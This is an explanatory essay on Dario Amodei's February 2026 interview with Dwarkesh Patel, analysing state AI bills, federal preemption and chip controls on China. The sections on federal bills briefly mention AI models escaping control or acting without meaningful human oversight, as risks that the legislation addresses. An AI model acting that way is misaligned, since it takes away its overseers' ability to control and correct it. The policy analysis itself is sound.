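# Dario Amodei on AI Regulation and Competition with China in His February 2026 Interview with Dwarkesh Patel

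## What did Amodei say, and what do his answers take for granted?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, he holds a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and was vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he and his sister Daniela left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It would have to obey most of the AI rules Amodei discusses, and it competes with the Chinese developers he wants to hold back.

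On 13 February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview lasting about two hours and twenty minutes. The first hour and a half covers how AI models improve, how fast businesses adopt them and how AI companies might make money. Regulation comes up at 1:31:19. Patel asked how a world with many AI systems, some of them hostile or just strange, could stay in balance when the ability to build them was spreading so fast. He then brought up a Tennessee bill that would make it an offense to knowingly train an AI to give emotional support. He asked why Anthropic had opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws if states pass laws like that.

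At 1:47:41, Patel turned to China and asked why it and the United States shouldn't both have very powerful AI. This last part of the interview also covers growth in poor countries, the written principles Anthropic trains Claude on, and Amodei's habit of writing long memos.

### Powerful AI, and when he expects it

Amodei dislikes the industry's usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), and speaks of "powerful AI" instead. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, gives the definition he has used ever since. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a keyboard, a screen and an internet connection. It can work on its own on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification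 when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In February 2026 he did not think such AI existed yet. If it did, he told Patel, everyone in Washington would know.

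Amodei put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt was about world events, such as a war over Taiwan, which could destroy the factories that make the most advanced chips. The rest was about tasks whose results are hard to check. Models can practice programming with automatic grading because a program either runs or fails, and he expected them to handle software work from end to end within a year or two. A novel or a plan for a mission to Mars can't be graded this way, but he was nearly sure that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to these because he already saw it happening.

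Amodei was less sure of his nearer forecast. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that powerful AI was one to two years away, or perhaps one to three, which means between early 2027 and early 2029. He changed his figures during the conversation (at one point he raised his ten-year estimate to 95% or even 99%), so the nearer forecast is best read as a rough guess.

Patel doubted that the models were so close. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and he had found no way to teach a model as he would teach an employee. He also cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% slower. Amodei replied that a model can already read about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and that this might be enough. He thought there was a good chance that the problem of lasting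 learning on the job would be solved within a year or two anyway. He said the productivity gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and guessed that coding models were speeding up its work by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Amodei's second assumption is that AI will spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but more slowly than the models themselves improve. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing at the start of 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. Even so, a large company that wants the product has to get it through legal and security checks and then explain it to thousands of staff. Medicine is slower still, because someone has to test and manufacture a new drug after an AI has designed it. Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after powerful AI, or possibly five, though he was skeptical that it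 would take that long.

Patel asked why, if all this was so near, Anthropic was not buying as many chips as it could. Amodei answered that a company must commit to data centers a year or two ahead. If it ordered a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year for the end of 2027 and then took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. So he runs the company on a more cautious forecast than his own hunch, while asking governments to prepare for the hunch to come true. There is some logic to this, since the two mistakes have different consequences, but it makes Anthropic's purchases weak evidence of what he believes.

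Most of his policy answers depend on this timeline. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would cover the whole period he is worried about, which is why he called ten years "an eternity". A delay of a few years in China's supply of chips matters most if those are the years when powerful AI arrives.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Both men kept returning to an essay that Amodei had published less than three weeks earlier, on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a 38-page sequel to "Machines of Loving Grace". Amodei told Patel that he had written it over the winter break, hoping that officials who read it would act faster.

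In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses appears around 2027, thinking ten times as fast as anyone else. He lists five worries. The country may have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists may hire its people. A dictator or a company may use it to seize power. Even if it is peaceful, it may put many people out of work. Finally, such rapid change may have unforeseen effects. The regulation part of the interview is mostly about the first two worries, and the China part about the third.

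In the essay, he says governments should intervene "as surgically as possible". He would start with transparency laws, which require AI developers to publish their safety procedures and tests, and add stricter rules as evidence of particular dangers emerges. California and New York had already passed such laws with Anthropic's support, and both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He called stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue regardless, though he moved some way from that position in his later 2026 essays. He said China should get no chips, chip-making tools, or data centers. This is the only answer that he explicitly says doesn't depend on his timeline. He writes in a footnote that he would withhold chips even if powerful AI were much further off.

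### Chips, laws and the advantage of attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Amodei told Schneider (2025) on *ChinaTalk*, a podcast about China and technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could build a model at or near the frontier.

Building such a model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei illustrates the typical pattern with invented figures: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods also keep cutting the cost of any given level of ability, by his guess about fourfold a year, and companies put the savings into smarter models. Training a frontier model therefore gets more expensive, while matching an older model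 gets cheaper. Patel's worry about AI spreading to everyone fits the falling cost of matching older models, whereas Amodei's hope of keeping China behind depends on the rising cost of frontier models.

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen explained that the American controls of October 2022 cover chips that exceed set limits on total processing power and on the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The United States also restricts the sale of the machines that make advanced chips.

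Both Congress and the states can pass laws on AI, but Congress can override state laws on the same subject. This is called preemption. Congress can replace the states' rules with a national standard, or it can forbid the states to act and put nothing in place of their laws, as the moratorium Amodei opposed would have done.

A situation is offense-dominant when attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Amodei worries most about biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then quickly vaccinate and treat huge numbers of people. He thinks attack and defense are more evenly matched in computer security, and he has some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest in it. But he adds that an even match would not save a country whose AI was much weaker than its enemy's. In the interview he applied the idea of offense dominance both to a lone attacker who harms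 everyone and to two rival states.

### What he had said about China before

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said he had spent a year at the American laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company, but never went to China. He thought the United States was "substantially ahead" and that the release of ChatGPT had been a starting gun for Chinese companies. He suspected that any limits the Chinese government put on AI for the sake of stability would last only until its leaders saw AI as a source of national power. He also discussed the practical danger of theft, admitting that Anthropic's security was not yet good enough to stop a truly determined state from stealing its models.

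By October 2024, Amodei had proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its aims, so that more of them would join and the remaining rivals would eventually find it better to stop competing. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy by itself, so he thought people who wanted that result would have to fight for it.

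In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model called R1 that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%, and Amodei wrote his essay on export controls to answer the suggestion that R1 had undermined the case for them. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, but Amodei argued that powerful AI would need millions, probably in 2026 or 2027. A country might smuggle in a billion dollars' worth of chips, he wrote, but it could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. If China got millions of chips, he thought, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He wanted to prevent military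 dominance, but wrote in a footnote that China should still share in the benefits for science and medicine.

A week later he gave Schneider another reason for wanting a lead. He said no law binds both America and China the way one law can bind every AI company in America, so if the two countries are level, neither can slow down for safety without falling behind. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months of it making its own systems safe. He placed the critical period in 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He was skeptical that the two governments would cooperate, though he thought they should try, and said that only very strong evidence of a danger to both countries was likely to change that.

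### His claims in February 2026

In the interview with Patel, Amodei made these claims about regulation and China:

- Several AI systems built in similar ways cannot be relied on to keep one another in check, so the world will in time need a new form of governance for them.
- A ten-year ban on state AI laws makes no sense while there is no federal plan to replace them.
- Congress should set one national standard for AI and forbid the states to depart from it.
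- AI rules should begin with transparency and tighten fast wherever evidence of serious danger appears, perhaps before the end of 2026.
- In rich countries, markets will bring people most of AI's benefits even if some legislators propose foolish laws.
- Slow drug approval is a bigger obstacle to those benefits than laws on chatbots, and people in poor countries are the likeliest to go without.
- Two rival countries with powerful AI could be in a more dangerous position than two with nuclear weapons.
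- At some point AI will give whoever is ahead a large security advantage, and democracies should have the stronger hand when countries negotiate the rules that follow.
- AI could make authoritarian governments very hard to remove, though it might also make dictatorship unworkable.
- Democracies can sell China the cures that AI discovers, but they should not sell it chips or data centers.

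## Would state AI laws take away AI's benefits?

Patel worried mainly that states would ban one use of AI after another before most people had a chance to try it. Amodei himself expects adoption to lag behind the models, which gives legislators time to act first. Patel argued that if a friendly chatbot already frightens legislators, AI that improves mental health or lengthens healthy life will frighten them more. Meanwhile, the bills he had seen did nothing about biological weapons or the other dangers in Amodei's essay, so the public could lose many of AI's benefits and remain just as exposed to those dangers.

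Amodei agreed that Patel's example, the Tennessee bill on emotional support, was "dumb". But he said most such bills never pass, and officials often interpret a bad law narrowly or don't enforce it. He also thought regulators in rich countries have a hard time stopping a product that makes a lot of money and is clearly the best one available.

### The Tennessee bill

Senator Becky Massey filed the Senate version, SB 1493, on 18 December 2025 (Patel gave the date as 26 December). The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455* (2026) would have made it a crime to knowingly train AI to do any of eight things. Some are plainly harmful: encouraging suicide or murder, posing as a licensed health professional, and urging people to cut themselves off from their families. Others are things many people like about chatbots: giving emotional support, acting as a companion, behaving so that a user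 might feel a friendship was possible, and simulating a human being in voice or mannerisms.

A violation would have been a Class A felony, Tennessee's most serious category according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50. Injured users could also have sued for their actual losses or a flat $150,000, plus punitive damages in either case. A court could have ordered the AI shut down until its developer fixed the problem, by retraining it if necessary.

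The bill was harsh and loosely drafted. Its definition of a chatbot leaves out customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. It isn't clear that those exemptions would have protected anyone, because the crime was training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines as roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026), published two days before the interview, concluded that the bill would outlaw core features of virtually every major chatbot.

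"Dumb" is a fair description of the text of Massey's bill, which treated all emotional support from chatbots as harmful. Amodei was less fair in guessing that the legislators had little idea what AI could do and found it scary, because the bill responded to a real concern. The *Research Plan* (2026) of the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a state research body, lists the reports that had alarmed people. In these, chatbot users, some of them children, allegedly developed delusions, withdrew from other people or harmed themselves. The plan also cites a study by the RAND research group in which about one in eight teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice.

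On 23 April 2026 the Senate replaced the bill's whole text with a plan for an advisory council on AI, and the House then replaced that with an order for TACIR to study the subject. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the House voted 88 to 0 and the Senate accepted the change by 26 to 4. The governor signed the bill on 22 May. The final version drops the proposed felony and requires a report by the end of January 2027, which could lead to another bill.

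TACIR counts four chatbot bills in Tennessee's 2026 session, including Massey's. Of the other three, one became a second study, one failed, and only one passed as a regulation. It forbids presenting an AI to the public as a qualified mental health professional. LexBlog reports that even this narrow bill drew an objection at a committee hearing from Senator Bo Watson, who said its wording might apply to developers and stifle innovation. The legislature also created a crime of "coercive suicide". According to the summary in FastDemocracy's *SB 1815*, the first draft of that bill was aimed at owners of AI systems that encourage suicide.

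The bill that failed outright is awkward for Amodei because it was close to the kind of transparency law he supports. It would have required AI developers to write safety plans and report safety incidents to the state attorney general. In this session the legislature dropped the felony he opposed, but it also dropped the reporting duties.

### How many bills become law

Amodei said that "the vast, vast majority" of state AI bills do not pass, and the counts support this. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found that 144 of 1,208 AI bills (12%) became law in 2025. In 2024, 99 of 634 passed. Most of the 2025 laws put no new duties on AI companies. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people), 22 applied only to government agencies, and 27, such as those setting up study groups, required nothing of anyone. Only 28, about one in every 43 bills introduced,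 placed specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

Opponents of state regulation tend to quote the larger of these figures. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that defends state child-safety laws, notes that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had cited 1,200 bills and described fifty states going in fifty directions. In a slightly earlier version of the same count, the institute found 26 laws that directly regulated AI companies.

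State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but had passed slightly fewer by 1 July. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), by Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure on the states may explain part of the drop.

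I would not take too much comfort from the failure rate, though.

 

A company that offers one chatbot nationwide has to satisfy the strictest large state, so a single law in California can matter more than dozens of failed bills elsewhere. The number of chatbot laws is rising quickly, even though most chatbot bills fail. In 2025, only two states, California and New York, passed laws on companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. By Brennen's count, 14 had become law by July, a success rate of roughly 11%, about the same as for AI bills in general. Both parties now support these laws. Eight of the 14 new ones came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control.

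### What the new laws forbid

Most of these laws would still let a chatbot like Claude be a thoughtful friend. Brennen describes the California and New York laws as the model for the rest. Those laws require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address particular risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The warning may irritate some users, but they could still use the chatbot.

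Some state proposals are stricter. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers AB 1064, a California bill on children's chatbots that the governor vetoed. One chamber in Michigan has passed a bill similar to the Tennessee idea, which the Future of Privacy Forum marks as restricting both humanlike or emotional systems and how developers train them. California's legislature passed another batch of AI bills in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several of them, on chatbots and independent audits, by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

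Patel's fear has the most support in health. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found that most of the health-related AI laws of 2025 forbid AI to diagnose patients, make treatment decisions or replace human providers on its own. Illinois passed one of the strictest that year. It bars companies from offering therapy delivered by AI, however good it might become, but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work. Tennessee's new law is narrower and stops companies from calling their chatbots therapists.

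A patient with a good therapist loses little from this today. Someone who can't find or afford one could lose more as the models improve, and this is the kind of lost benefit Patel had in mind. The counts of bills and laws don't show how large the loss is, because they don't measure what people have stopped using or whether they were better off with it. People in Illinois can still confide in general chatbots.

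Industry groups complain instead that the laws do harm together, even where each one is tolerable. Engine says a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Jones (2026), writing for a trade association of technology companies in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, also warns of conflicting definitions and higher compliance costs. Both groups have an interest in stressing the costs, but the point is plausible, and the burden would be heavier for a small company than for Anthropic.

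Patel was also largely right that state legislators are not writing laws about the worst dangers. MultiState.ai singles out two of the 144 laws of 2025 as AI safety laws, the California and New York acts on frontier models. In 2026 Illinois required yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, and Connecticut protected whistleblowers at such developers. States have passed many times more laws on deepfakes alone.

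### Colorado and the hope of lenient enforcement

Amodei said that officials in Tennessee might see that a law would mean shutting off everything and decline to apply it that way. Colorado is the best test so far, because it passed a broad AI law and then had to decide what to do with it.

The Colorado AI Act of May 2024 set rules for "high-risk" AI systems, those that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops several duties, including impact assessments, but keeps duties to inform consumers and document the technology when an automated tool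 materially influences an important decision. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, told CBS News that the old act "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

This fits Amodei's general optimism, but the mechanism was different from the one he described. Companies objected to the act, the federal government pressed states to hold back, and legislators rewrote it; nobody quietly ignored it. Businesses spent two years not knowing which rules would apply to them, and the uncertainty may continue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, which is due to start on 1 January 2027.

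Colorado's attorney general has said that while companies adjust to the new law, he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" of the rules under it and a separate chatbot law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general later and doesn't define the violations it mentions. A cautious company will therefore base its plans on the text of the law, and may withdraw a useful feature that no official would have punished.

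Lenient officials would have helped even less with the original Tennessee bill, because it let private individuals sue. Even if prosecutors chose not to bring silly cases, thousands of users could each have sued for $150,000.

Amodei conceded that weak enforcement also affects laws meant to stop something bad, which have "this problem as well". The problem may be worse for safety laws. Someone hurt by a chatbot knows about it and can complain or sue. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons, there may be no victims until many people are harmed at once, so the law depends on officials who look for violations before any harm occurs. If Amodei is right that states often fail to enforce their AI laws, the laws he helped to pass could also go unenforced.

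### When a profitable product can be stopped

In his last argument, Amodei expects the money at stake to protect good products. This is his most ambitious argument, since it would hold even if many bad bills passed. His evidence was the sale of advanced chips to China, which he thinks is a bad outcome. By his account, nearly everyone in Congress, in both parties, holds views that favor blocking those sales, yet the sales go ahead "because there's so much money riding on it".

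The chip case is a single, fairly unusual example. The seller is among the richest companies in the world, and it needed to persuade only one administration. A startup with an AI therapist has far less influence and would have to win in state after state. The government also chose to permit the chip sale, rather than trying and failing to stop it.

Rich countries have stopped valuable technologies before. Nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government closed eight reactors and set dates for closing the others, and the last three shut down in April 2023. The reactors could have kept earning money. Their owners went to court and eventually obtained about €2.4 billion in compensation, but the reactors stayed closed.

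Genetically modified crops are an even closer comparison, because European governments kept most of them out before they could become established. American farmers adopted them quickly, and more than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton grown in the United States is now genetically modified. By the early 2020s, farmers in the European Union were growing only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, most of it in Spain. Europe still imports large amounts of genetically modified soy for livestock feed, which farmers depend on and shoppers rarely see.

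Amodei could answer that neither technology was "clearly the best available alternative". People still argue about the cost of nuclear power, and European farmers had ordinary seed that worked. But this answer makes his rule hard to test, because people can say after any ban that the technology's advantage wasn't clear enough. In both cases, most voters lost nothing they could see. German households got the same electricity from other sources, and European shoppers found the same food in the supermarket. Both industries also needed official permission to operate, so governments could stop them by withholding or revoking it.

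General chatbots are in a much stronger position. People use them every day and would notice at once if they disappeared, and in most places a company needs no license to offer one. Amodei's argument works well for them, and the retreat in Tennessee is at least consistent with it. The argument works less well for the future benefits that most concerned Patel. A treatment that no one has received has no users to defend it, and if a state bans it early, residents may never learn how it could have helped them.

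## Should federal law override state AI laws?

Congress could override state laws to end the patchwork that worries Patel. Amodei told Patel that the ten-year moratorium was "a crazy thing to do", but he called preemption "fine" if it came with a federal standard.

Some federal standards set a minimum that states can exceed. Many states, for example, require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. Other federal standards also prevent states from adding their own requirements. Congress has fixed what appears on the nutrition label of packaged food, and no state may require a different label. Amodei wants a standard of this second kind, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting a federal standard in their place.

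Amodei said preemption would have to be "done in the right way" but didn't explain what that meant. In the same answer, he imagined that AI might make bioterrorism a serious threat later in 2026. In that case, he said, Congress should require classifiers, which are AI filters that block dangerous requests, and the states should act if Congress didn't. But the states couldn't do so if a federal standard barred them from setting stricter rules. The standard Amodei wants would therefore need some quick way to be tightened if it proved too weak.

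### The moratorium and its defeat

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The clause contained no federal safety rules.

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to get past a filibuster. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, a budget bill can't include measures that have little to do with spending or revenue. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this in June by rewriting the clause so that states seeking money from a federal broadband program would have to comply with the moratorium.

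Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* that month and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

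That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed. It is also a poor measure of support for the kind of preemption Amodei accepts because, as he correctly said, senators had no federal standard in front of them.

Supporters soon tried again. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

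### What the president could do alone

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. The order could pressure states but could not override their laws. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can do that. The president therefore also told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

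In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and it opposed creating a new federal regulator. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. These recommendations were closer to the moratorium than to Amodei's standard, because they would have removed the state laws on frontier models without creating a new body to replace them.

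The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had mostly dealt with the subject by trying to override state safety laws. By June, Trump had signed an order asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

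### The case for a moratorium

A California law on training can determine which models Texans get, though they have no vote in California. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with such problems. But courts may not solve them. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

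A moratorium would also work quickly. Congress may need years to agree on a standard, and meanwhile a small company has to follow every new state law. Supporters add that this burden puts American companies at a disadvantage against China. That argument is weaker, since China also regulates AI and requires companies to register public chatbots with the government. The state laws on frontier safety put most of their duties on a few very large developers, which can afford the legal costs.

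A moratorium on state AI laws would have a precedent. In 1998, Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years to protect a young industry. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Opponents of an AI moratorium can also cite this example, because it shows that a temporary ban can become permanent.

### The case against it

Congress might never write the federal rules that were supposed to follow a moratorium on state AI laws. It debated a general privacy law for years while about twenty states passed their own. A moratorium could make federal action even less likely, because companies that face many state laws have a reason to ask Congress for a single one, and a moratorium would remove that reason.

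If powerful AI arrives when Amodei guesses, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that began in 2025 would also have left states unable to respond for the first six to eight years of it. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to object to the ban's length, but would still have to explain why no government should act in the meantime.

States also learn from one another's mistakes. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, found that later state bills moved away from liability and toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The three most important, in California, New York and Michigan, would all have made large developers publish their safety plans. On frontier safety, at least, the states were writing several similar sets of rules rather than fifty different ones.

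The case against a ten-year ban on state AI laws is stronger than the case for it, even for someone who dislikes most of those laws. Uniform rules are worth having, but the ban would have achieved them by blocking the only AI safety laws likely to pass at the time.

### A standard with a ceiling

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules with preemption. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

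The draft's limits on state law covered far more developers than its main safety duties did. Those duties fell on frontier developers, which, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, had to have more than $50 million in revenue. But the draft barred states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". For ordinary models, this came close to a three-year moratorium on state rules about development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft could also have overridden three existing state laws on frontier developers. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

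The draft would probably have blocked the original Tennessee bill, because that bill regulated training. But it would not have helped Patel much, because it left alone state laws that apply once a model is in use. Tennessee could still have banned companies from offering such a chatbot.

Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main duties:

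- It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities and risks. They must also report serious safety incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
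- The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must let a licensed outside body keep checking whether their precautions are adequate. If that body finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
- The secretary may suspend a model that poses such a risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh findings.

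A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The July bill barred states from putting new duties on AI developers in three areas that the bill itself regulated: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary doesn't make clear whether the bill also covered older laws, since it refers to "new" obligations but names California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets.

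This was close to what Amodei had described in February, and it partly solved the problem of a standard that can't keep up. Officials would have to review the requirements for safety plans every year and could tighten them without a new law. But under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the computing needed to match a given model falls fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about a sixteenth of the computing. That developer might fall outside the federal rules, and the preemption clause might stop states from covering it.

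### Where the law stands in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these proposals. The July bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

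The main bills since then have taken the opposite approach to state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It still relies on outside bodies to check developers and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

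Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a 3 December release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would also use independent evaluators, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor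 – not a ceiling" in her congressional office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, says the proposal leaves room for Utah and other states to add safeguards.

None of the three fully meets the condition Amodei set in February. They all supply the federal rules the moratorium lacked, but they also let states differ, which he said a national standard should not do. The July version of FRONTIER came closer, though only in its three areas. Amodei may have grown more flexible. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for mandatory testing and government power to block models but doesn't discuss preemption.

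A federal floor has a practical advantage if Amodei's timeline is right. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even a bill signed in early 2027 would not fully apply until the second half of 2028. If Congress overrode state laws at the start of that wait, it would create a short moratorium during the years he worries about most. Under a floor, however, large developers may have to satisfy several sets of safety rules.

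None of these bills, with or without preemption, would have much effect on the state laws that worried Patel. They deal mainly with catastrophic risk, so states could still limit AI therapists and companions. To remove those limits, Congress would have to write its own rules for such products or forbid states from regulating them.

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

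## Which AI safety rules does Amodei support, and when?

In February 2026, Amodei wanted transparency laws first, and binding rules only where evidence had shown a particular danger. Such a rule could, for example, require companies to use classifiers against biological weapons. He told Patel that the evidence might come "as soon as later this year". The main bills before Congress in December 2026 go further than he asked in February, as they would let the government block dangerous AI models.

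### Why he wanted to wait

Amodei's main reason was that people who write rules early tend to write the wrong ones. He had seen this at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy lists the tests and safeguards the company imposes on itself as its models improve. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei admitted that the policy had often drawn lines that seemed important beforehand but silly afterwards. He went further in his June essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", writing that with a fixed list, requirements that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when that happens, but Congress might need years to fix a law.

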